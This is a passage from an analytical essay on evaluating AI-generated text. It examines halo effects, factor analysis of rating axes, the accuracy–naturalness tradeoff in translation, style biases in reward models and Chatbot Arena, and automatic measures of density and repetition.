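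The definitions also make some overlap with coherence likely. *Why Do You Feel This Way?* (2022), a study of summaries of social media posts, used the same four axes. Its instructions told raters to count repetition as a coherence error and redundancy as a relevance error, so one repeated sentence would lower both scores. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), which had ChatGPT rate the SummEval summaries, defined coherence by how the sentences fit together. But it then told the rater to consider "the quality of the summary as a whole", which is close to asking for an overall score. A list from a 2005 summarization conference, quoted in *MeanSum* (2018), had separate items for non-redundancy and for structure and coherence.

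Repetition seems to lower both coherence and relevance scores in SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues measured how often each system repeated a pair of neighboring words within a summary. Across systems, this had a rank correlation of −0.38 with the experts' coherence scores and −0.46 with their relevance scores, but only −0.01 with their consistency scores. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few systems, but they fit the idea that one kind of defect lowers a summary's scores for both coherence and relevance.

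The crowd workers' scores look like a halo effect. One summary reported that a Buckingham Palace guard's slip was caught on "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers' averages on the four axes all fell between 2.8 and 3.2. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the workers' overall view of a summary may have biased their separate scores. The workers may also have been inattentive, since giving nearly everything a 3 would produce similarly flat scores, and their scores had almost no correlation with the experts'.

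Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, built a multitrait-multimethod table from the three experts' ratings of 17 systems. For coherence and relevance it gives these correlations, with the averages worked out from its entries:

| Correlation between | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts' coherence scores | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Two experts' relevance scores | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.76 |
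| One expert's coherence and relevance scores | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.67 |
| One expert's coherence scores and another's relevance scores | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.65 |

An expert's coherence scores predicted the same expert's relevance scores nearly as well as they predicted another expert's coherence scores. The experts could distinguish some axes, since an expert's coherence and consistency scores correlated at only 0.09 to 0.41. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the experts may have been rating the same underlying characteristic when they scored coherence and relevance.

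They don't discuss the last row, but it makes personal halo an unlikely explanation. If each expert's general impression had linked the two scores, the correlation should have been clearly lower when the scores came from different experts, but it was only 0.02 lower on average.

One reason for caution is that the experts could see each other's scores in the second of two rating rounds, when they rechecked scores that were far from a colleague's. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. One expert's impression could have spread to the other two this way, and it would then no longer look like one person's view.

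The table also seems to compare systems rather than individual summaries. Ranking the 17 systems by their published averages gives a correlation of 0.68 between coherence and relevance, close to the 0.69 that Xiao and colleagues report for the experts' combined scores. The effect of an expert's irritation with one summary would mostly average out over 100 articles, so it could easily be absent from these correlations.

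More recently, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) tested for halo using individual texts. Their paper, *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, is mainly about LLM judges, but they needed to know whether halo had affected the human scores they used as a standard. They divided the texts in SummEval and three other datasets into two groups, those with similar scores on all axes and those whose score on one axis differed from the rest. They reasoned that halo would affect raters to different extents, so raters should agree less about the second group. Agreement was similar in both groups, and they concluded that halo was less likely to have affected the human scores.

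This is only partly reassuring, because a halo effect that influenced all the raters equally wouldn't lower their agreement. The groups were also formed using the human scores themselves. If the halo effect made the raters give a padded but orderly text low scores on everything, that text would have ended up in the group with similar scores. The second group therefore contains only texts for which the raters separated the axes.

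### Grouping ratings with factor analysis

Factor analysis estimates how many unobserved qualities, called factors, would account for how a set of ratings rise and fall together. It treats each rating as the sum of one or more factors and something unique to that rating. A loading measures how strongly a rating depends on a factor, usually on a scale from −1 to 1.

If two ratings depend on the same factor, the model predicts their correlation by multiplying their loadings. Xiao and colleagues estimated loadings on the coherence factor of 0.90 for the first expert's coherence ratings and 0.88 for the second's, so the predicted correlation is 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.79. If two ratings depend on different factors, the model also multiplies by the correlation between those factors.

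Xiao and colleagues used the confirmatory version of the method, in which the researcher specifies the factors in advance. They assumed four, one for each SummEval axis, and the model fitted the ratings very well. But the estimated correlation between the coherence and relevance factors was 0.86, while no other pair was above 0.68.

Little separates coherence from relevance in the model's predictions. The second expert's relevance ratings had a loading of 0.85, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.90 × 0.86 × 0.85 = 0.66 between these ratings and the first expert's coherence ratings. If coherence and relevance were the same thing, the prediction would be 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77.

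With 1,700 summaries, a gap of that size is probably not due to chance, so coherence and relevance are unlikely to be identical in these data. But a correlation of 0.86 means they share about three quarters of their variance. The good fit doesn't show that they are separate either, because a model that merged them into one factor might have fitted almost as well, and Xiao and colleagues don't report one.

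Exploratory factor analysis derives the groups from the data. Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) applied it to the TextQ-German dataset in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*. They gave German speakers no definitions of axes and asked them to rate each machine-written summary or translation on a scale from 0 to 6 between two opposite adjectives, such as "precise" and "vague".

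The researchers started with about 40 adjective pairs for each kind of text and cut these to about 20 after a small preliminary study. In the main study, 425 participants completed the survey on summaries and 350 completed the one on translations, each rating three texts. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 10 to 20 ratings for each of 40 summaries and 45 translations. They then dropped adjective pairs that fitted no factor well or fitted two about equally. Eight pairs remained for each kind of text. For the summaries, they formed these factors:

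| Factor | Adjective pairs and loadings | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | complete–incomplete (0.94), precise–vague (0.88), coherent–incoherent (0.84), logical–illogical (0.80) | 54.4% |
| 2 | simple–complicated (1.00), straightforward–complex (0.78) | 14.3% |
| 3 | unambiguous–ambiguous (0.73) | 10.6% |
| 4 | predictable–unpredictable (0.70) | 2.6% |

The first row makes it harder to separate density from coherence. Shaib and colleagues treat vagueness as low density, but in these ratings a summary that seemed vague usually also seemed incoherent. Judging by the second row, the German readers thought a summary could be complicated and still coherent, whereas the slop guide counts text that takes a lot of effort to follow as incoherent. If the readers were right, the guide's Coherence code already combines two qualities.

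The ratings of the translations suggest that density may also combine two separate qualities, vagueness and long-windedness. "Precise–vague" again belonged to the largest factor, but "direct–ponderous" grouped with "simple–complicated". The German word for "ponderous" is "umständlich", which means roundabout or long-winded. Vague and long-winded sentences can both have low density under the slop guide, but readers' ratings of vagueness varied with incompleteness, while their ratings of long-windedness varied with difficulty. Vagueness may therefore be much harder to separate from incoherence than wordiness is.

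Several things limit how far this result extends to the prose of current chatbots:

- The summaries were at most five sentences long and came from older systems, some of which simply copied sentences from the source. One of them describes a nineteenth-century writer of hymns as the first ambassador of the People's Republic of China. Text that goes wrong this badly may seem vague, illogical and incomplete all at once.
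- The instructions asked participants to disregard content as far as possible. Density and relevance both concern content, so the study could only measure how informative the language sounded.
- Two of the four factors for summaries consist of a single adjective pair. With only one pair, nobody can tell a real quality from a peculiarity of the words.
- The adjective pairs that the researchers dropped for fitting two factors might have shown where the qualities overlap.
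- The final model fitted well, but a model with four factors and eight pairs has so much freedom that it could hardly have fitted badly.

Pham and colleagues later collected ratings for 77 summaries from newer models, including GPT-4o. To keep the survey short, they used only the adjective pair with the highest loading on each factor. The pair for the first factor was "complete–incomplete", so the newer summaries have no separate coherence rating, and the ratings can't show whether coherence and precision still correlate.

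### Why thin or crowded text can seem incoherent

Halo and overlapping definitions are measurement faults that researchers could in principle fix. Research on reading suggests another cause that would remain even with perfect raters and definitions.

According to a theory that the psychologist Walter Kintsch and his colleagues developed from the 1970s on, readers turn a text into propositions, roughly its separate statements, and link the ones about the same things. They fill gaps in the text from what they already know. The better the propositions connect in the reader's mind, the more coherent the text seems.

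Density can disrupt this process in two ways. When a text is thin, the reader has little to link. The padded kettle answer says that scale builds up over time and that many people find dealing with it worthwhile. Neither statement leads to the other, and someone who arrives at the vinegar may well wonder what the first two sentences were for. When a text is too dense for its reader, the statements arrive faster than the reader can link them. Take this invented sentence:

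> Acetic acid dissolves carbonate scale, releasing carbon dioxide, while citric acid also chelates the calcium.

To a chemist, this is a single clear comparison between two acids. A reader who doesn't know that limescale is mostly calcium carbonate can't tell why calcium comes up, and might reasonably call the sentence disconnected. Its parts are in the right order, but that reader needs another sentence to explain the connection, which would make the text less dense and more coherent.

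If this account is right, coherence should be highest at some middle level of density, and that level should be higher for experts than for beginners. The correlation between the two axes would then depend on which texts were sampled. If most were padded, the denser ones would seem more coherent, and the axes would look like one quality. If most were overcrowded, the denser ones would seem less coherent. In a sample with many of both, the correlation could be close to zero even though density strongly affected coherence.

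*Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), by Danielle McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues, shows that the effect of making connections explicit depends on what the reader already knows. Students read biology texts in versions that differed in how explicitly the sentences were connected. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the explicit versions. Students who knew more did better with the less explicit text on some questions that required deeper understanding, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves.

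The experiment also shows how hard it is to change only one axis. To make a text more explicit, the researchers replaced pronouns with nouns and added connecting words, but they also added explanations that tied unfamiliar ideas to familiar ones. The explicit versions were longer and contained extra information, so a difference in learning between the versions could come from better connections, the added content or both.

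### Texts that do well on only one axis

SummEval also offers some evidence for keeping coherence and relevance separate, because a few of its systems did better on one than on the other. NEUSUM and BanditSum are extractive systems, which build a summary by copying sentences from the article. The experts gave them about 3.8 for relevance but only about 3.2 and 3.3 for coherence. This makes sense, because a copied sentence may not follow naturally from its new neighbors in the summary. GPT-2, which hadn't been trained for the task, scored higher on coherence (3.6) than on relevance (3.3). It ranked 7th of the 17 systems on coherence and 16th on relevance.

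If the experts had recorded only a general impression, these systems shouldn't have differed in opposite directions. The differences are modest, but how the systems work plausibly explains each one.

The overall result depends on which systems are in the sample. Without GPT-2, the rank correlation between coherence and relevance rises from 0.68 to 0.79. Two or three more systems like it would have made the axes look much more distinct, even with the same experts and definitions. Xiao and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, checking whether the test texts can distinguish performance on the different axes. The systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019. Current models seldom put sentences in a senseless order, so coherence probably varies less in their texts and may have a different relationship with relevance.

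A better test would not depend on what systems happen to produce. Researchers could start with good answers, make one kind of change at a time, and ask different groups of people to rate each version:

| Change to a good answer | Density | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the sentences in a random order | Same | Lower | Same |
| Add two generic sentences at the end | Lower | Nearly the same | Slightly lower |
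| Keep the answer but change the question | Same | Same | Lower |

These results are what we would expect if the axes are separate and people can judge them separately. Neither SummEval nor TextQ-German made such changes, since both used texts as the systems had written them. Li and Chaturvedi note that researchers often test LLM judges with edited texts, but that such edits are difficult to construct for some axes, including the relevance of a summary. For example, removing a summary's main point usually also leaves a gap in the account, which makes it less coherent. Relevance is easier to change in answers to questions, because researchers can change the question without changing the answer.

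Each sentence must still make sense on its own after the text is shuffled. If shuffling separates a pronoun such as "it" from the noun it refers to, the reader loses information as well as the order, and a lower density score would be accurate. The researchers would therefore need to replace most pronouns with nouns before shuffling.

Even if they do this, raters may still give the shuffled version a lower score for density, though it has exactly the same words. That could be halo, or people may really get less out of disordered text. The researchers could find out by asking some readers to write down what they learned. If readers of the disordered kettle answer can list the mixture, the soaking time and the warning as completely as readers of an orderly version, the low density score is halo. If they can't, the raters have noticed a real loss, and restoring the order will make the answer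 more informative without adding any words.

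## Testing whether style is separate from information

Here are two more invented replies to the question about limescale:

> Boil milk in the kettle. The scale will be gone in ten minutes.

> I'm no expert, but I think that boiling half vinegar and half water might possibly help.

The milk reply is crisp and wrong, while the vinegar reply is hesitant and right. The slop taxonomy puts their faults in different groups, Factuality under information quality and Tone under style quality. Someone who defends that division could be making any of three claims:

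- Style and information vary separately in texts, so a text can do well on one and badly on the other.
- Readers weigh them separately, so each makes its own contribution to how good a text seems overall.
- Readers can judge one without being swayed by the other.

The two replies show that style and information can vary separately. Showing that readers judge them separately takes different evidence, because a reader might believe the milk reply because it sounds confident.

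### Accuracy and naturalness in translation

Translation is a good test of whether style varies separately from information, because the source text fixes the content while the translator chooses the wording. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that, beyond a certain point, a translation system can become more natural only by becoming less accurate, and vice versa.

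Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd. Japanese honorifics cause the same problem more often, because English would have to state the social relation between the speakers.

The general argument depends on their definitions. Accuracy is how well a translation captures the meaning of the source or of a trusted reference translation. Naturalness belongs to a system's whole output and not to single sentences. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could reliably tell its translations, taken together, from texts that people originally wrote in the target language. The argument then goes as follows:

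1. A system that ignores its input and prints random sentences from German newspapers is perfectly natural and useless, so naturalness doesn't bring accuracy with it.
2. Now take the most accurate system possible. Its translations use words and constructions in certain proportions, and it is perfectly natural only if ordinary German has exactly the same proportions.
3. What counts as natural German shouldn't depend on whether the source was English or Japanese, but the output of the most accurate system does depend on that. An exact match would be a coincidence.
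4. The most accurate system is therefore almost never perfectly natural, whichever accuracy score a developer uses.

Flamich and colleagues then define a curve, A(N), as the highest accuracy any system can reach with a naturalness of at least N. They prove that A(N) never rises as N increases, because a stricter minimum leaves fewer systems to choose from. If the measure of naturalness meets a further mathematical condition, the curve also bends downward, so each equal increase in N lowers A(N) by at least as much as the one before. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, but Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan.

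To draw an approximate curve, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of every English sentence in the test set of WMT24, a translation competition. They then picked the best translation of each sentence under many different weightings of accuracy against naturalness. They present the resulting curve, which sloped and bent downward, as confirmation of the theorem, but their way of picking translations guarantees that shape. When the translation with the highest weighted total is always picked, giving naturalness more weight can never raise the average accuracy. The curve can show only that the most accurate candidate often wasn't the most natural one, and how much of one quality had to be given up for the other.

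The systems that entered the competition are a better test. Human annotators had marked their errors under the MQM scheme, so Flamich and colleagues could calculate separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The two scores rose together among the weaker systems, but among the strongest, the more accurate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly in translation from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. Some of this is also unavoidable, because a system counts as one of the strongest only if no other system beats it on both scores. However, a single system could have had the best score on both, and none did in those language pairs.

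The most useful case is the entry from the company Unbabel, which dominated the automatic scores even though human raters preferred other systems. Flamich and colleagues explain that Unbabel had clearly tuned its system for Comet, an automatic score that they class as a measure of accuracy. The human ratings fit this explanation because they were strong for accuracy and weaker for fluency, a difference that Comet alone would not have shown.

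A single score could combine accuracy and naturalness, but whoever sets the weights decides which system ranks first. Flamich and colleagues suggest that a legal document needs more accuracy and a novel more naturalness, and they recommend plotting systems on both axes.

These results support the view that the two axes vary separately. As with the SummEval summaries, the correlation between them depends on which systems are in the sample, and here it changes sign. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), a later paper on the same tradeoff, reports a related problem in the tests that researchers use to compare automatic metrics, where the mix of data favors metrics that track accuracy over those that track fluency.

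The tradeoff may be much weaker for chatbots. A translator has to express whatever the source contains, but a chatbot can often choose facts that are easy to put into plain English. Many of its drafts are also far from the point where improving one quality would worsen the other. For instance, cutting the filler from the padded kettle answer would improve both its information and its style. Naturalness is also only one part of style, since a perfectly natural translation of a badly organized article would still be badly organized.

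### What an overall score depends on

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines how readers weigh different faults. Its language models are long out of date, but its design is still one of the clearest. It uses 900 answers to requests to summarize a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were human-written references.

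One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- faulty grammar or spelling
- claims to be a person or to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. None of them had seen the list of errors.

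Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score by subtracting an amount for each error present. They used a lasso, which penalizes large weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. Six of the ten error types received some weight. Refusal had the most, while factual error and misrepresentation had much less. The four types with no weight each occurred in under 1 percent of answers, so the regression had very few examples to learn from, and the result doesn't show that readers are indifferent to harmful content.

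The lasso's penalty can also reduce the weight of an error just because it is rare, but that doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors. Crowdworkers found factual errors in about 6 percent of the answers and refusals in only about 2 percent, yet refusals had the largest weight.

The low weight could mean that readers don't care much about factual errors, or that they don't notice them. Unlike a refusal, which is obvious, a wrong date looks just like a right one. The error checkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the people who gave only overall scores had no such instructions.

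Another result suggests that readers' scores depend on whether they notice errors. The error checkers also gave overall scores, and these correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the other group's scores did. This isn't proof, because a person who has just ticked "factual error" may feel obliged to lower the score. Either way, the weights depend partly on what readers have been asked to look for, so they aren't a stable measure of how much readers value style and information.

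### Changing one feature at a time

Features of ordinary answers tend to occur together. Long answers have more lists, for example, so it is hard to tell whether readers like the length or the lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by making pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness.

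The test used 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Three people compared each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. Because the model wrote both versions, any general habits it had would appear in both.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these decisions with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of pairs on average. The figure was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, and about 15 percent for list structure. The added features had a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model.

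The reward models' training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of the two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model could learn from such data that lists and technical words are signs of quality, and then apply that rule too widely.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took the losing answers from existing training examples and had GPT-4o add one of the features to them. They then trained the reward models further on these examples, in which the answer with the added feature always loses. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The effect differed a good deal by feature:

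| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and training on the new examples weakened it. A developer who treats a feature of style as always bad will therefore make the model worse wherever readers want that feature.

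The experiment supports the claim that style affects preferences independently of information, but mainly through the lists. In the published example, about the benefits of exercise, the list version gives the same three benefits as the plain one, but numbered. The longer version adds that the exercise could be jogging or cycling, for at least 30 minutes daily, so a reader may prefer it for that advice rather than for its length. The vague version leaves out the link between exercise and diabetes risk, so it differs in information by design.

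The people who judged the lists picked the answer they preferred and briefly explained why, but they didn't rate accuracy or completeness separately, so their choices can show that they like lists, but not whether a list makes the same facts seem truer or more complete.

### How public rankings control for style

Since 2024, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) has tried to remove the influence of style from its visitors' votes. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, described the method in *Does style matter?* (2024).

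The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every language model a strength. The difference between two strengths determines how likely each model is to win a vote:

> log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B

Style control adds a term for each measured feature:

> log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × difference in length + 0.031 × difference in lists + 0.024 × difference in headers + 0.019 × difference in bold text

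Each difference is divided by the two answers' combined total. A 20-token difference in length therefore counts as about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but about 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). LMSYS then rescales the differences to make the weights comparable. If one unit on the new scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56 percent of votes between equally strong models.

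A computer estimates the strengths and the style weights together from all the votes. The new strengths are meant to show how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

In the August 2024 data, controlling for both length and formatting moved Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling for either one alone put Grok-2 mini 15th. The effects of length and formatting overlap because long answers usually have more formatting. Adding length to the equation reduces the weight of lists from 0.111 to 0.031.

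*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone, using a language model to sort answers by tone into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". Positive tones helped a model and neutral ones hurt it, though length still had by far the largest weight. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said that the Llama version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

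Arena still uses style control. According to its *FAQ*, one reason it uses Bradley-Terry is that extra features are easy to add. In August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for models that search the web, because style affects those votes differently. This implies that the style-controlled ranking was the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections unrelated to style, for votes cast in the middle of a normal conversation. One removes an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other removes an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

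Arena also releases some of its votes, so outsiders can check how much surface features matter. In *chatbot arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 98,000 votes from 11 features, such as word count, bullet points and hedging, without using the meaning of the answers. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Style, or something correlated with it, therefore helps predict which answer wins, but leaves most of the outcome unexplained.

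### When length and formatting carry information

Style control may also remove some of the effect of information. An answer about cleaning a kettle is longer if it includes the soaking time and a safety warning. If voters prefer it for the warning, the regression attributes that preference to length because it has no term for the facts in the answer. A model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information would then rank lower than it should.

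Formatting can also inform. Numbered steps show the reader what to do first, which the disordered kettle answer failed to do. Even an unpleasant tone can be part of what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had made requests like "Roast me".

LMSYS acknowledged that length can be hard to separate from quality. On a reasoning question, for example, explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better. LMSYS described its analysis as observational and hoped to run randomized trials.

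*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which LMSYS cites as a precedent for its own correction, adjusts an automated benchmark for answer length. It treats length as an undesirable mediator, meaning a route by which a model gains votes it shouldn't get credit for. That makes sense when the extra length is padding, but not when it is a needed warning. The correction brought the benchmark closer to Chatbot Arena's ranking and made it harder to game with long answers. But Arena voters also favor longer answers, so agreement with their ranking can't show that the correction has separated information from length.

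Style control can also remove too little. The 2024 version had no term for confidence or flattery, so votes won through either still counted toward a model's estimated strength. The adjusted ranking helps identify models that depend on long, heavily formatted answers, but it doesn't rank models by how informative their answers are.

A better regression would include a count of the correct and useful facts in each answer. Researchers could then compare answers with the same facts but different lengths. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores rose with length only until answers began to repeat themselves, which suggests that readers were rewarding the extra content more than the extra words.

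### Whether style changes judgments of fact

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people can judge one quality without being influenced by another. In one test, they showed annotators an answer that the same model had written to a different request, and told them to judge its factuality regardless of the request. For example, a correct recipe for sloe gin should still count as factual when the request was about bicycles.

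The annotators noticed the swap and gave the misplaced answer the lower rating over 97 percent of the time. They correctly marked it down for irrelevance and for misrepresenting the request. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in misplaced answers, though neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors.

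This is a halo effect caused by a fault of information, not style. Irrelevance affected judgments of truth, which is also a matter of information. The rates for repetition and formatting didn't increase, so the annotators could still judge some visible features of style in an answer they knew was bad.

A further experiment did vary style. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new answers, adding hidden instructions to make some of them cautious or assertive, and others simple or complex. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors as before. The researchers themselves carefully checked a smaller sample to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, they report these rates of factual error:

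| Hidden instruction | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Tone also affected judgments of repetition. The researchers found repetition in 10.5 percent of the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found it in only 1.2 percent.

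Complexity had less effect on judgments of fact. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1 percent of the simple answers and 4.4 percent of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0 and 18.6 percent. So some features of style may sway readers much more than others.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The researchers' percentages match samples of about 50 to 60 answers for each instruction, with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the difference could be partly chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. Each crowdworker figure uses the majority judgment of about four people, so an error that only one of them spotted wouldn't count. But this would lower all three rates, so it doesn't readily explain the reversed order.

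A more serious problem is that the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cohere's Command 52B normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin. When told to be cautious, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertive answers may therefore have contained errors that were harder to find, such as a wrong quantity in a recipe. If so, the crowdworkers could have missed those errors even if the tone didn't affect their judgment.

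Overall scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), as rated by a third group of people. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of the effect is unclear, since confident wording may make an answer seem better, or a good answer may seem more confident. At the same level of quality, Command 52B was less assertive than Llama 2 13B, which is further evidence that assertiveness and quality can vary separately.

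To test whether style is separate from information, researchers would need to vary the wording while keeping the claims identical. They could write a set of short answers, put a known false statement in half of them, and word each answer both hesitantly and confidently. Different readers would see each version and mark what they thought was false, some from memory and others with time to look things up. If only the readers working from memory missed more errors in the confident versions, the remedy would be more checking. If readers with time to check also missed more, the confident wording was probably stopping them from looking.

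### Which of the three claims holds

Style and information vary separately. Some translation systems did better on style and others on information, and models could reach similar quality with different degrees of confidence. This justifies separate codes for, say, Tone and Factuality, but not every boundary between the taxonomy's groups, because none of these experiments compared Coherence with Density.

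Readers weigh style and information separately only in a loose sense. They prefer some answers rewritten as lists even when the facts hardly change, and they penalize answers for irrelevance and factual errors. But the weight of style can't be given as a single number, because how much an error counts depends on whether readers were asked to look for it.

Crowdworkers probably can't judge facts without being swayed by style. Trained editors may do better, and Hosking and colleagues think that training and incentives would help, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test judgments of density. A confident tone might make a padded paragraph seem informative, or make the padding more annoying.

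Until someone finds out, it would be safer not to have the same person judge both style and facts from the same page. One person could list an answer's claims in plain words, and another could check the list without seeing the original. For the milk reply, the checker would see only "boiling milk removes limescale", without the confident tone that might make it more believable.

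## Scoring each axis automatically

Having different people judge style and facts takes time, and paying one editor to read one news article already costs several dollars. Researchers would therefore like software to do the scoring, using either a formula that counts something in the text or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

A score for one axis should change when that quality changes and stay the same when only another quality does. For example, a density score shouldn't fall when someone shuffles the sentences of a good answer, because the answer still contains the same information in the same number of words. Many tests measure only a score's overall agreement with people, which doesn't show whether the score meets either requirement.

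### Measuring density

Shaib and colleagues propose two measures of density. The first comes from information theory. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the surprisal of the word that actually follows is:

> surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

If a model gives "world" a probability of 0.9 after "in today's fast-paced", the word's surprisal is only 0.15 bits, while a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next word, based on the model's probabilities. Shaib and colleagues use GPT-2 to calculate entropy for each token, then record the mean over the text and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which measures how unevenly the information is spread.

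A higher mean is usually taken as a sign of more information per word, because predictable words tell the reader little. Shaib and colleagues instead take it as a sign of low density, but give no reason when they describe the measure. One possible reason is that the next word is harder to predict in vague text. Almost any noun could follow "the various", whereas hardly anything except "vinegar" could follow "equal parts of water and white". But padding also contains stock phrases, which are easy to predict, so it may push the mean both up and down. Comparing passages that editors marked for Density with unmarked ones would show which effect is larger.

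Predictability is an unreliable measure of how informative a text is. Random words, misspellings and unusual words such as "effectuated" are hard for a model to predict but don't inform anyone. A common fact can be easy to predict and still be new to the person who asked.

The second measure, idea density, counts the kinds of word that usually carry a statement:

> idea density = (verbs + adjectives + adverbs + prepositions + conjunctions) / all words

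The method then adjusts the count for some common sequences of words. A higher value is supposed to mean more information.

The annotation guide's own example of filler, which begins "In today's fast-paced modern world", makes a good test. It has 33 words. Leaving out the auxiliary "has" and the "to" in "to consider", a count by hand finds about 18 ideas:

- seven adjectives (fast-paced, modern, cutting-edge, important, various, complex, multifaceted)
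- four prepositions (in, to, and "of" twice)
- three verbs (become, consider, contribute)
- three conjunctions ("and" each time)
- one adverb (increasingly)

Its idea density is therefore 18/33, or 0.55. In an invented factual sentence, "Vinegar contains acetic acid, which dissolves the limescale in a kettle," only 4 of the 11 words count (contains, acetic, dissolves, in), which gives 0.36, so the measure ranks the filler above the factual sentence. The adjustments might change either count by one or two, but the filler's count would have to fall by six for its score to drop to 0.36.

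The formula also fails to separate filler from useful content in the padded kettle answer. The empty opening sentence, about looking after a kettle, and the one useful sentence, about boiling vinegar and water, each have 11 words and about 6 ideas, so both score 0.55. The formula counts grammatical parts that could carry a statement, and filler often has many of them. For example, it counts "multifaceted" because the word states something about the issue, even though the reader can't use it.

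### Measuring repetition, viewpoint and difficulty

For repetition, Shaib and colleagues use a compression ratio:

> compression ratio = size of the text / size of the text after compression

File compression replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher compression ratio. In "Eating during the race matters, so remember to eat during the race", the second "during the race" takes almost no space to store. Changing the sentence to "Fueling matters, so remember to have something" would lower the ratio without adding any advice. The ratio therefore measures repeated wording and mostly misses repeated facts. It also tends to rise with length, because a longer text has more earlier strings to point to, so a 55-word answer hardly compresses.

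Templatedness needs a measure that ignores the words themselves. The software replaces each word with its part of speech and looks for sequences that recur, called templates. Shaib and colleagues report how many templates a text contains per token:

> templates per token = number of templates in the text / number of tokens

The three training sessions in the marathon answer each contain the sequence noun, article, noun, "to", verb, as in "run a week to build". The measure would detect this pattern even though the sessions differ. The compression ratio and the template count come closest to what their codes describe, because software can count repetition.

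The measure for Bias is the share of words that a published word list marks as subjective. It can show that a review contains little opinion, but not whose opinion it is. "Viewers have praised the photography and criticized the ending" probably contains two subjective words, yet the critic hasn't given a view. A low share also isn't always a defect, since a bus timetable should have one. A one-sided account of an economic policy could easily have the same share as a fair one if it replaced the criticism with praise.

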